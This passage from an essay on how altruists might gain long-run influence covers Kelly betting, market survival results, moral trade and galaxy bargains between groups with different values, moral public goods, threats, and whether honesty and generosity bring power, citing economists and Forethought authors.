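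In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much to stake to make your wealth grow as fast as possible over a long sequence of bets. For a simple bet, the Kelly fraction is the expected gain per unit staked, divided by the odds. Here the expected gain is 0.2 and the odds are 1 to 1, so she should stake 20% of her wealth each time. A win then multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. In a typical run of ten rounds she wins six and loses four, and ends up with 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22 times her starting wealth, which is growth of about 2% a round.

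The table shows what happens to one unit of wealth over 100 rounds. In the typical case, she wins exactly 60.

| Stake each round | Expected wealth | Typical wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

If a bettor stakes twice the Kelly fraction on a bet that is in her favour, her expected wealth rises more than fortyfold, but in the typical case she loses a fifth of her money.

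Kelly's rule is best for someone who values money logarithmically, meaning that every doubling is worth the same. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades, including in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), that a long horizon doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt it. He also insisted that a Kelly bettor can still lose heavily, however long the run.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's rule but concedes both points. He describes a simulation in which even Kelly's rule is risky by most people's standards. Bettors started with 1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14%. Out of 1,000 runs with the full Kelly stake, 166 ended with more than 100 times the starting money, and the median run ended with about 17 times. But 130 runs made no money, and the worst ended with 18, a loss of more than 98%.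 With half the stake, only 46 runs made no money, but only one grew more than a hundredfold.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) explains why risk neutrality gives such different advice. A lucky run adds its probability times its payoff to expected wealth. Over a long horizon, nearly all of the total comes from runs with one particular frequency of wins, and a risk-neutral bettor chooses her stake for the sake of those runs, even though she will almost certainly never see one. If she stakes 40% of her wealth each round in the 60% bet, that frequency is about 78%. Winning 78 rounds out of 100 would turn one unit into 3.3 million, but her chance of winning that often is only about one in 9,000.

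In the model, a risk-neutral investor would not give up even a small part of her long-run growth rate to learn in advance how many rounds she will win. She already stakes everything, which would be best if she knew she would win every time, and no other case matters much to her expected wealth.

How much an altruist would stake depends heavily on how bad she thinks it is to lose everything. Eden and colleagues also consider a person who values wealth w at w − 1/w. She is nearly risk-neutral when rich but dreads losing everything. By their formula, she would stake about 37% each round. An altruist might value her wealth roughly this way if she expected someone cruel to decide matters in her absence.

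### Which investors survive

Economists have studied a similar contest among traders in a market. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) build on their earlier results and those of Sandroni (2000) to examine which traders keep consuming a share of the economy's output and whose share shrinks to nothing.

In the simplest case, all traders are equally patient and value money logarithmically. Each trader bets on events in proportion to how likely she thinks they are, so the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a careful reasoner's confidence in rival theories changes with new evidence. If only one trader has the right probabilities, she ends up with all the wealth.

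In the general case, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = ln(β) − I

Here β is her discount factor, which is higher for more patient people, and I measures how far her probabilities are from the true ones. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time and a trader thinks it happens 50% of the time. Her I is about 0.02, so to keep up she would need a discount rate about 2 percentage points lower than that of a trader who knows the true probability. If she faces one such event a year, her mistake cancels the 2-point advantage that patient savers had in the earlier wealth examples. Future-focused people are especially likely to make such mistakes when they bet on events too distant to check.

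The index doesn't include attitudes to risk. If a bold trader and a timid one are equally patient and hold the same beliefs, neither drives out the other. People whose goals always call for more resources therefore seem to have no advantage, but the theorem depends on three assumptions that may fail in the cases that matter here.

- **Nobody has linear preferences.** Every trader's wants level off, and the first bit of consumption is so precious to her that she never risks being left with nothing. The woman who stakes everything is outside the theorem.
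- **The economy doesn't grow without limit.** Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if total output grows too quickly.
- **Markets are complete.** People can buy a claim on any event that affects them. In another paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they show that without such markets, the shape of people's wants can affect who survives, and traders with accurate beliefs may not win. Nobody today can buy reliable insurance against losing a world war.

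Under the savings formula, (r − d)/θ, wants that level off slowly help a saver get richer relative to others, as long as the economy grows fast enough to keep the return above her discount rate. Suppose an altruist and her neighbour both have a discount rate of 1% and earn a return of 5%, but θ is 1 for her and 2 for him because his wants level off faster. Her wealth grows by 4% a year and his by 2%, though they are equally patient. In a stagnant economy, the return falls to their shared discount rate, so both growth rates fall to zero and her advantage disappears.

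Risk attitudes matter more when funds follow fixed rules and reinvest what they earn. Hanson's *Dreamtime Finance* describes research on competition among such funds, in which a version of Kelly's rule wins. If you think land will make up 30% of the world's wealth in the distant future, the rule is to put 30% of your fund into land today, whatever its price. A small fund that does this grows faster than funds following any other fixed rule. Hanson expects such funds to dominate financial markets eventually unless the world coordinates to block them, and he thinks the main obstacle is getting them to reinvest most of their gains. If he is right, funds that invest as though money had logarithmic value will outgrow even those whose owners value money linearly and invest accordingly.

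### Separate bets and shared bets

A group whose members bet independently can take risks that would be reckless for one person. Suppose 1,000 altruists with the same goal each have one unit of wealth, and each stakes everything for ten rounds on the 60% bet. If their bets are independent, about six of them have any money at the end. Those six have 1,024 units each, so the group holds about 6.2 times what it started with. The chance that everyone loses everything is about 0.2%. If all 1,000 bet on the same event instead, that chance rises to 99.4%, although the group's expected wealth is the same.

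This protection weakens if the betting continues. After 20 rounds, the chance that any independent bettor still has money is below 4%. The group can avoid this by dividing its money equally among all 1,000 members after every round. About 600 members then win each round, and the total reliably grows by close to 20%, but each winner has to give up 40% of her money. Without this sharing, the group's influence depends on whether six members who have become a thousand times richer still want what the other 994 wanted.

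Similar results hold in biology. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* finds that all members of a population can safely behave the same way if their risks are independent. If a shock hits everyone at once, some survive only if individuals behave differently. Stern (2010), in *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking*, simulated a contest between a risk-seeking species and a cautious one, using gambles that left average fitness unchanged. The cautious species had the advantage when offspring did not inherit gains and losses. When offspring inherited even a small fraction of them, the risk-seeking species won overwhelmingly, even if a losing gamble left 90% of individuals sterile. Stern compares this to human families passing on property and culture. A foundation that lets later altruists use one founder's winnings would have the same effect.

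Real investments fall between the two extremes. In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Christiano (2013) rejected the idea that a small donor should be risk-neutral because she provides so little of her cause's money. Most investors spread their money across similar assets, so if she loses 10% in a bad year, the other donors probably do too, and the cause is short of money just when she has less to give. Trammell makes the same objection in *Against much financial risk tolerance*, though he thinks small donors have more reason to take risks peculiar to one venture, as a startup founder does. One critic replied that the needs of the world's poor depend much less on the stock market than a typical investor's do, so people who give to the poor can bear more market risk.

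That reply is weaker for people who want influence over the long run. Christiano proposed that they should care about their expected fraction of the world's wealth, which depends on everyone else's fortunes as well as their own. Suppose the world will be worth either 200 or 50 units, with equal probability, and a bet gains an investor 3 units if the world is worth 200 but loses her 1 unit if it is worth 50. She gains one unit on average, but her expected share of the world's wealth falls, because the gain is 1.5% of the larger total and the loss is 2% of the smaller one. Christiano still favoured risky assets, because stocks have returned much more than safe investments in the past and he suspected that other altruists were investing too cautiously.

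Forethought expects people with linear preferences to end up with most resources in a very rich future, partly because others will turn down risky options with high average returns, such as exchanging safe resources nearby for uncertain ones far away. This depends on whether the risks are independent. A large group of risk-takers will almost certainly gain if each distant galaxy's chance of being occupied is separate from the others', but they will probably win or lose everything together if one hidden fact determines whether all the galaxies are occupied.

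Staking everything can lower a group's expected influence when the bet is large compared with the world. Suppose altruists own 1% of all wealth, any winnings are new wealth, and everyone else's holdings stay the same. With 1,000 separate bets, ten rounds would probably raise the altruists' share to about 6%. With one shared bet, they would have a 0.6% chance of owning 91% of everything and would otherwise own nothing, so their expected share would fall to about 0.55%. If a group started with a thousandth of that wealth, it would still own only about 1% after winning every round, so the same shared bet would raise its expected share about sixfold, although it would most likely end up with nothing.

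## Trade between people with different values

Trade can increase a minority's influence much faster than saving can, and without the luck that gambling requires. If two groups want different things, each can give up things it cares little about in return for things it cares a lot about. A small group with unusual aims may then achieve far more of them than its own wealth would buy.

### Deals between moral opponents

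*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants animals to suffer less, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he would find giving up meat only slightly inconvenient. Victoria cares about the poor, though not enough to give them 1% of her income every year. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give the 1%, so each makes a small sacrifice for something they value more.

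People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. They can make this deal even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two original gifts together as worth $500 to their own side, so the deal is worthwhile if they each think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as it does for their own side's campaign.

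Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, asked 2,244 Americans about a deal like this. They imagined having $100 to give to their party, or to their side of the abortion debate, and meeting someone who planned to give the same amount to the other side. In the party case, 86% said they would agree that both should give to a charity such as a children's hospital instead, and 73% said so in the abortion case. But the money was imaginary, and people with stronger views, who are the most likely to donate in real life, were less willing to agree.

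Pelc's model helps to explain their reluctance. A dollar for your own party is worth γ to you, a dollar for the other party is worth −γ, and a dollar for the charity is worth α. If you both give $100 to your parties, the gifts cancel out and you get 0. If you both keep the deal, you get 200α, however partisan you are. But if you secretly give to your party while your opponent keeps the deal, you get 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever γ is larger than α. Strong partisans gain as much as anyone else from an honest deal, but they gain more by cheating and lose more if the other side cheats. The most common main worry on the survey's list, chosen by a quarter of the people, was that the other person would not keep the deal.

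Ord separates two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, and that he wouldn't have stopped without the trade. Receipts, or a deposit that Paul would lose if he cheated, can help with the first. No contract can secure the second, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done.

Few schemes for trade between people with different moral views have got far. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main American parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades. Ord suspected legal problems, while Pelc reports that it ran out of funds. Deals between moral and material interests have done better. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 such swaps have followed,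 according to Pelc. It is also easier to check whether a forest is being protected than whether someone is keeping to a promised diet.

### How power affects the terms

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements in a winner-takes-all contest for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and both are equally likely to win, the expected value of fighting is 50 for each.

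The welfarists and the ecologists can both do better by making a deal. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals while keeping some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. If each side thinks this deal is 60% as good as total victory, both prefer it to a fight.

Now suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get x out of 100, the ecologists get 100 − x²/100, so the first concessions cost the ecologists very little. One standard theory of bargaining, the Nash solution, predicts that the two sides will choose the deal with the largest product of their gains over fighting:

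(x − 20)(20 − x²/100)

This is largest when x is about 33, which leaves the ecologists with about 89. The welfarists get two-thirds more than the 20 they could expect from a fight, without becoming more powerful. Tomasik stresses that a group's power determines how much it can demand. He therefore wouldn't want a small movement to settle early for small concessions if it expects to grow.

A minority can achieve much more if the majority can meet its demands cheaply. In their Forethought essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of digital beings whose welfare most people care little about. Suppose the majority owns 99% of all resources, and treating these beings well would cost it 0.5% of what it owns. The minority could cover this cost with about half of its 1%. The minority's values would then determine how everyone treats digital beings, including those that belong to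 the majority.

### The Milky Way and everything else

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a bargain over galaxies. Most people in their example have common-sense moral views and would be nearly satisfied with a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way. A few are total utilitarians, who think a world is better the more wellbeing it contains, and so value every galaxy. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get almost everything they want.

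Suppose there are a million reachable galaxies, and the minority starts with a claim to 1% of each. The majority values the Milky Way at 99.9 out of 100 and all the other galaxies together at 0.1, while the minority values all galaxies equally. Without a trade, the majority gets 99 and the minority gets 1% of what it wants. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the rest, the majority gets 99.9 and the minority gets 99.9999% of what it wants. The trade increases the minority's share of all resources about a hundredfold without requiring anyone to save for centuries or change their mind.

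The majority might bargain harder and keep half of the distant galaxies. It would then gain slightly more from the trade, and the minority would still have about fifty times its starting share.

The terms of the trade depend on how much the majority values distant galaxies. If distant galaxies account for a fraction w of everything the majority values, and the minority starts with a share m of all resources, the majority will accept a trade only if the minority gets at most m/w of the distant galaxies. The table shows this limit for a minority that starts with 1%.

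| Part of the majority's value that lies in distant galaxies | Most the minority can end up with |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | all of them |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 99.9999% (every galaxy counts equally) | 1% |

The timing of the bargaining could matter a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who mainly want comforts might accept little in a trade today. Once they are extremely rich and have all the comforts they want, any linear preferences they have will determine what else they ask for, and they will demand more.

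In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a public discussion of the essay and others in its series, Moorhouse described a coherent form of optimism based on such bargains. On this view, if giving others what they want sacrifices little of what you value, and vice versa, you can be confident of securing a future you would think great. He added that this optimism is less secure than it first appears, though not hopeless.

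### When both sides have linear preferences

In the last row of the table, the majority, like the minority, values every galaxy equally. Each galaxy that one side gains is then a full loss to the other, so trade helps neither. Tomasik notes that if two groups have linear preferences and mutually exclusive aims, they don't even gain by agreeing to share instead of fighting, provided the fight itself uses up and destroys no resources. This is because each group values a sure third of everything as much as a one-in-three chance of everything. He also considers someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. This person would prefer a coin toss for all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half, because if M is the total amount of matter, the coin toss is worth M²/2 on average and the guaranteed half is worth (M/2)², which is half as much.

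Groups with linear preferences can still trade if they want different raw materials. In another of Tomasik's examples, one side needs planets for their iron and the other needs stars for their energy. Such groups might also trade because they want to use resources at different times or have different attitudes to risk.

Groups with different values could also use the same resources for both their aims. If one group cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. If each group owns one galaxy, even the best possible compromise is worth only two galaxies to each of them. For a hundred equal groups to gain a hundredfold, they would need a way of life that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards.

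Groups with similar values may find it especially hard to trade with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods. Neither places much value on a temple to the other's god. Either of them could trade more easily with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Altruists can gain less from trade if many other people also have linear preferences. Suppose everyone starts with equal wealth, one person in 1,000 is an altruist, and everyone with modest wants sells their claims to distant galaxies. If altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general, as MacAskill and Moorhouse guess, they would end up with about 1% of those galaxies, ten times their starting share. They could gain much less by trading with the owners of the other 99%, who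 also have linear preferences.

If every altruist has linear preferences, this guess implies that a tenth of all people have them. If great wealth or long reflection raised that share to half, altruists would be only twice as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population, and their advantage would shrink from tenfold to twofold. The paper mentions both possibilities and calls its figure a rough guess. The figure also counts altruists of every kind, who may disagree with one another about what is good.

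### Things everyone values a little

A different kind of trade works best when everyone has linear preferences. It requires people to share at least one goal, even if none of them cares much about it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, published in February 2026, starts with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. They value their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the shared good and don't care about anyone else's.

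Acting alone, each person fills their galaxy with simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all fund the shared good instead, it fills a million galaxies, each worth 0.001 to every person. Everyone then gets a value of 1,000, although nobody has become less selfish.

More generally, suppose n people have equal resources and each values the private good k times as much as the shared one. If they each spend their resources on the private good, each gets a value of 1. If they all fund the shared good instead, each gets n/k, so they all gain if n is larger than k. With k at 1,000, a group of 2,000 people would double the value each of them gets, 1,000 people would break even, and 500 people would lose half.

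If a dictator with the same values owned all million galaxies, he would put nothing toward the shared good. Simulations would be worth a million to him and the shared good only 1,000, and there would be nobody to make a deal with.

The earlier example of 10 billion people with $10,000 each also meets the condition for a deal, because the people in it value the shared good only 5 billion times less than simulations of themselves. If everyone matches everyone else's contributions, each dollar a person gives adds $10 billion to the shared good, which that person values twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Each person then spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the shared good.

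Goods like this are called moral public goods. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did too. The name comes from Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods*, which describes an imaginary kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant, and a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. Each noble cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together, so he cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. A coin he gives away is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as a coin he keeps. But if a tax takes one coin from every noble, the peasants get a thousand coins, which together are worth ten times as much to him as the one he lost.

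One reader of *Moral public goods* thought Christiano had chosen the numbers so that people were just charitable enough to support redistribution. This objection gets weaker as the group grows. With a thousand nobles, the deal works if each noble values a coin of his own between 1 and 1,000 times as much as one given away. With 10 billion people, the upper limit is 10 billion. Another reader thought that people would try harder to coordinate if they truly cared about ending extreme poverty, and that they give to be seen as good, if only by themselves. If so, they would gain much less from a deal in which everyone pays.

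### Free riders and other ways it can fail

Each person in the galaxy example would most like to keep his own galaxy while everyone else funds the shared good. If the other 999,999 people contribute, he gets 999.999, and he can add 0.001 by joining them or 1 by filling his galaxy with simulations of himself. Everyone is in the same position, so without some way to enforce the deal, they all end up with 1 instead of 1,000.

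Governments solve this problem with taxes, and all million people would vote for one here. But taxes also make people pay for things they don't value, and a majority may refuse to fund what a minority cares about. Social pressure probably works only in communities of hundreds or thousands. Forethought at first hoped advanced technology would let people solve the problem with voluntary contracts, but found free riding surprisingly hard to stop. For example, people might change their own values so they no longer wanted the good and had no reason to pay for it.

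The authors therefore favour spreading power widely under a government that can tax, but they doubt this would help for all kinds of preferences. The evidence about charity suggested that people might spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on moral causes, whatever it buys. If they do, neither coordination nor a wider spread of power makes any difference.

Spreading power can even reduce spending on the shared good if people's private wants are intense but limited. Suppose 1,000 people have 100 units each. Each wants up to 60 units of a private good and values each of those units 2,000 times as much as a unit of the shared good. Even if all 1,000 match one another's contributions, each will still buy the private good first, so together they spend 60,000 units on it and 40,000 on the shared good. A dictator with the same wants and all 100,000 units would keep 60 and spend 99,940 on the shared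 good.

The people who coordinate may also choose a narrower cause. Suppose a nationalist values a unit of benefit to her nation 100 times as much as a unit of benefit to the world. She has a billion compatriots with the same values, out of 10 billion people who all care about the world. A deal with only her compatriots matches each of her units a tenth as many times as a deal with everyone, but she values each unit 100 times as much, so the deal is worth ten times more to her. Some widely shared goals are also bad. Forethought mentions people who coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which could be worse than spending the money on themselves.

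### Shared values without altruists in power

In the galaxy bargain, the altruistic minority gains influence because it ends up owning far more than it started with. The million people who fund a shared good still own what they owned before, but they advance a goal they all have, though none of them puts it first, at the expense of their selfish aims.

Suppose one of the million is an altruist who cares only about the shared good. A deal raises the number of galaxies devoted to that good from one, her own, to all million. The outcome is almost the same as if she had taken over the world, although she controls no more than before. But if her idea of the good differs from the one the others share, she has the same small influence and gains nothing from the deal.

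This second route to a good future requires that many people have some power, that there is a way to make them all contribute, and that they share a good goal. It doesn't depend on Christiano's premise that people who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it. If these conditions hold, what people agree on may matter more than how selfish they are. Christiano relied on people who put altruism first with at least some of their wealth, but this route could work even if everyone involved would spend nothing on others when acting alone.

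### Cooperating with people you will never meet

Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, a way to fund shared goods without contracts or taxes. Its premise is that the universe, or a larger multiverse, may contain vast numbers of people who make decisions much as you do but whom you can never contact or affect. If you choose to fund a good that you all value, your choice is evidence that they will do the same.

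Suppose a woman values simulations of herself 1,000 times as much as a shared good. For each exact copy of her, there are 10,000 people who think like her and value the shared good but don't care about her simulations. If she funds the simulations, her copies probably do too, but if she funds the shared good, the 10,000 others probably do as well, which is worth ten times as much to her. Even if other people's choices are only weakly linked to hers, they can matter as much if there are enough of them. A million people whose choices are each only 1% as closely linked to hers count for as much as 10,000 people whose choices match.

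This reasoning removes the temptation to free ride, because if she keeps her money, she should expect the others to keep theirs. It applies even to a dictator who rules everyone on Earth, because a dictator can still have partners elsewhere.

Trade with people too distant to reach depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about how things turn out. Causal decision theory counts only what your action causes, and a gift made here causes nothing in places the giver can't reach. Even givers who accept the evidential theory have to believe that the distant people exist and that those people's choices correlate with their own. Researchers at Forethought disagree about how often people who reason alike would have different private values, and so about how much this kind of trade could achieve.

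### Threats

Trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards, but people can also use the ability to make binding agreements for extortion. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for something he doesn't value at all. Paul and Victoria could walk away from their deal and be no worse off than if they had never met, but Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would be without Alice, whether or not he gives in to her threat.

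Suppose Bob has 100 units, and Alice can spend 1 unit to make animals suffer in a way he considers as bad as losing 30 units. He would give her up to 30 units to prevent it. Someone who didn't care about animals would give her nothing, so Alice's threat works only because Bob cares. If he gives in to five such demands, each for 30% of what he has left, he ends up with about 17 units. He could threaten her in return, but he would have to be willing to hurt someone. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who make them freely.

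Ord foresaw a mild version of the problem. A man who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord wasn't very worried, because people would stop offering payment if the offers made things worse overall, but Alice doesn't have to wait for an offer.

Carrying out threats can do a lot of damage with few resources. If a unit of resources used for harm does 20 times as much damage as a unit used well does good, then using just under 5% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel all the good done with the rest. On a view that limits how good the future can be but not how bad, the same small fraction could make the future bad overall.

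Bob could make it known that he never gives in to threats. If Alice believes him, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. But she can also commit to carrying out her threats, and if neither backs down, the animals suffer. A law against threats would help if everyone accepted it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that groups with different values would agree to one or that it would last. They acknowledge that they haven't studied threats in depth and say that little has been published, partly because writing about threats could make them more common.

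Moral public goods could make threats easier, because a group that funds one shared good gives an extorter a single target. Forethought doubts that this would leave the group worse off overall by its own standards. The arrangement might still be bad for people who care mainly about preventing suffering, because they bear the risk and get less of the benefit.

MacAskill, in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, thinks trade between groups with different values is the most likely way to get a future close to the best possible. A reader asked whether extortion would still be a problem if there are objective moral truths, since more intelligent people should be better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. It could be, because someone who extorts others may know that cruelty is bad and not care.

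MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1% of the best possible. He now puts it at 5–10%. One of his main reasons for thinking it is well above 1% is that people with good values might trade with everyone else. But he sets aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which could come about if, for example, someone carries out threats.

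## Whether honesty and generosity bring power

Victoria could only trade with Paul if she believed he would keep to their deal. If people can tell who is honest, honest people should get more deals and better terms, and over time more money and power. People with good values would then have an advantage that doesn't depend on centuries of saving. But cheats can imitate honest people, generous people pay for things that others enjoy, and some institutions promote ruthless people.

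### The chance of meeting again

Game theorists study honesty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two merchants trade by post, and each can send good wares or cheat by sending rubbish. The table shows what a merchant earns from one deal.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant is honest | 3 | 0 |
| Merchant cheats | 5 | 1 |

If two merchants trade only once, each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. Two calculating merchants will therefore both cheat and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by trading honestly.

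Now suppose that after every deal there is a chance w of another one. Each merchant stays honest until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. A merchant who stays honest can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). If she cheats now, she gets 5 today and 1 in every later deal, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Honesty is at least as good when

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

When the chance of another deal is 90%, honesty earns 30 and cheating earns 14, but when the chance is 40%, honesty earns 5 and cheating earns about 5.7.

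If a merchant is more forgiving, the chance of further deals must be higher for honesty to be her partner's best choice. A merchant who follows tit for tat, the rule that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, copies whatever her partner did last time. Cheating her in every other deal is more profitable than dealing honestly unless the chance of another deal is at least two-thirds.

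Patience also encourages honesty, because a merchant who cares less about later deals acts as if those deals were less likely. Suppose the merchants meet once a year with a 52% chance of meeting again. A merchant who values next year's profit at 99% of this year's has an effective w of about 0.515 and stays honest, while one who values it at 95% has an effective w of 0.494 and cheats. But a patient egoist is as honest as a patient altruist here, since both are only protecting their future profits.

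Honest people also need enough other honest people to deal with. If w is 0.9 and merchants meet at random, honest merchants earn more than cheats only if they make up more than 1/17 (about 6%) of all merchants. If only one merchant in a thousand is honest, the honest ones can still earn more than the cheats, but only if at least about 5% of their dealings are with each other.

### Choosing partners

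People can often choose whom they deal with, so generosity can increase their earnings by attracting partners. Suppose a joint project makes 10 units of profit. A woman who asks for only 4 of them gets three projects a year and earns 12, while a man who insists on 6 gets one project and earns 6. But if she asked for only 1 unit per project and had time for five projects, she would earn 5, less than he does. People gain from being more generous than their rivals, but further generosity earns them nothing extra once they have all the partners they can use.

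In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience can be profitable even when nobody would catch you cheating. An owner might want to open a shop in a distant town, where she can't check the manager's books. With an honest manager, she gains 40 and the manager earns 20. With a dishonest one, she loses 60 and he makes 50. A purely calculating manager would cheat, and the owner knows this, so she never opens the shop and he gets nothing. A promise to be honest wouldn't help him, because he would break it. A manager who would feel too guilty to cheat gets the job and earns 20, as long as the owner can recognize this.

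Frank thought that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people trustworthy, and that signs of these emotions, like blushing, are hard to fake. In experiments he ran with colleagues, people talked to strangers for half an hour and then predicted better than chance who would cheat in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

Judging character better than chance may not be enough to make honesty pay more than cheating. The owner in the example makes money on average if more than 60% of the people she hires are honest. Suppose half the applicants are honest, and 80% of the honest ones and 40% of the cheats seem honest in an interview. Two-thirds of those who seem honest are, so she profits on average by hiring them. An honest applicant then earns 16 on average (80% of 20), while a cheat earns 20 (40% of 50). Honesty pays more only if fewer than 32% of cheats seem honest. If more than 53% do, she hires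 nobody.

Frank also explained why honest people don't drive out cheats completely. Suppose merchants make one-off deals with the payoffs in the table, and a merchant can pay 0.5 to make sure a partner is honest. An honest merchant who checks earns 2.5. One who doesn't check earns 3 times the fraction of merchants who are honest, so checking is worthwhile until that fraction reaches five-sixths. While honest merchants check, cheats can deal only with each other and earn 1. When honest merchants stop checking, cheats earn more than them. The population therefore settles at about five-sixths honest.

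In all these cases, the reward comes from being thought trustworthy, which a skilled impostor can also achieve. And a trustworthy person can still have bad values. A man who wants to make everyone's grandchildren worship in his temples may pay his debts on time and keep every promise. He will get the same loans and partners as an honest altruist.

### Paying for what everyone enjoys

Generous people may lose power relative to those who benefit from their giving. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out what happens when people decide separately how much to give to something that benefits everyone.

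Suppose Nora and Hugo have 100 units each and both benefit from a hospital. Each values what they keep at its natural logarithm. Nora values the hospital at the logarithm of its total budget, and Hugo values it a quarter as much as she does. Nora gives 50. Hugo would give only if the budget were otherwise below 25, so he gives nothing. If Nora had given nothing, he would have given 20, so her 50 adds only 30 to the budget.

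Now suppose that they both double whatever they kept, and then decide again without looking ahead.

| Round | Nora gives | Hugo gives | Nora keeps | Hugo keeps | Nora's share of what they keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 3 | 17 | 67 | 83 | 333 | 20% |

Nora's share falls from half to a fifth. It then stays there because Hugo has become rich enough to pay for most of the hospital himself. If he didn't care about the hospital at all, her share would keep falling, to about 0.1% after ten rounds. So an altruist's losses depend a lot on whether the people around her care at least a little about the same things.

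Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that moving money between people who both give can have no effect. If a government took 10 units from Hugo and gave them to Nora in the third round, she would give 10 more and he would give 10 less, so each would keep as much as before. But a tax that makes Hugo pay in the first round does help Nora, which is one attraction of the enforced deals about moral public goods.

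Nora got the hospital she wanted, but the claim that altruists gain influence over the future is about what they will control later, and by that measure she has lost.

### Generosity inside the group

Generosity can also help a group win wars. In *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles asked how altruism could have evolved among early humans when it leaves the altruist worse off. They simulated conditions that early humans probably faced and found that neither altruism nor parochialism, which is hostility toward people outside one's own group, could survive alone. The two could evolve together because they helped groups win conflicts.

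*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) gives the simulation's rules. The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 agents, all tolerant and none altruistic. When two groups meet, the chance that they interact peacefully is the product of their fractions of tolerant agents. If they don't, the chance of war is the difference between their fractions of parochial altruists, who do the fighting. The group with more parochial altruists wins or draws, and some of these fighters die on both sides.

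Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another are parochial altruists, and everyone else is tolerant. The groups are hostile in 68% of their meetings (1 − 0.4 × 0.8), and hostility leads to war 40% of the time, so about 27% of their meetings end in war. The group with more parochial altruists wins 70% of these wars and draws the rest. If everyone in both groups were tolerant, they would never fight.

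A parochial altruist risks his life for his neighbours, who have good reason to admire and trust him. But he also uses the power his group gains from its solidarity to kill strangers, so his values are bad by the standards of anyone who cares about strangers. The simulation shows only that altruism could have evolved this way, but it gives a reason not to assume that people who are generous to their own side will be kind to everyone else once they are in charge.

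### Institutions that promote the ruthless

In the chapter "Why the Worst Get on Top" of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek argued that governments that try to run a whole economy according to a single plan tend to put bad people in charge. Such a government needs a large body of supporters who agree on the plan's goals. Hayek believed that thoughtful people tend to disagree with each other, so a leader will find it easier to recruit people with few firm convictions and unite them by hatred of an enemy. Once in power, the regime has cruel jobs to fill. People with scruples refuse them, so the jobs and the promotions that follow go to people without scruples.

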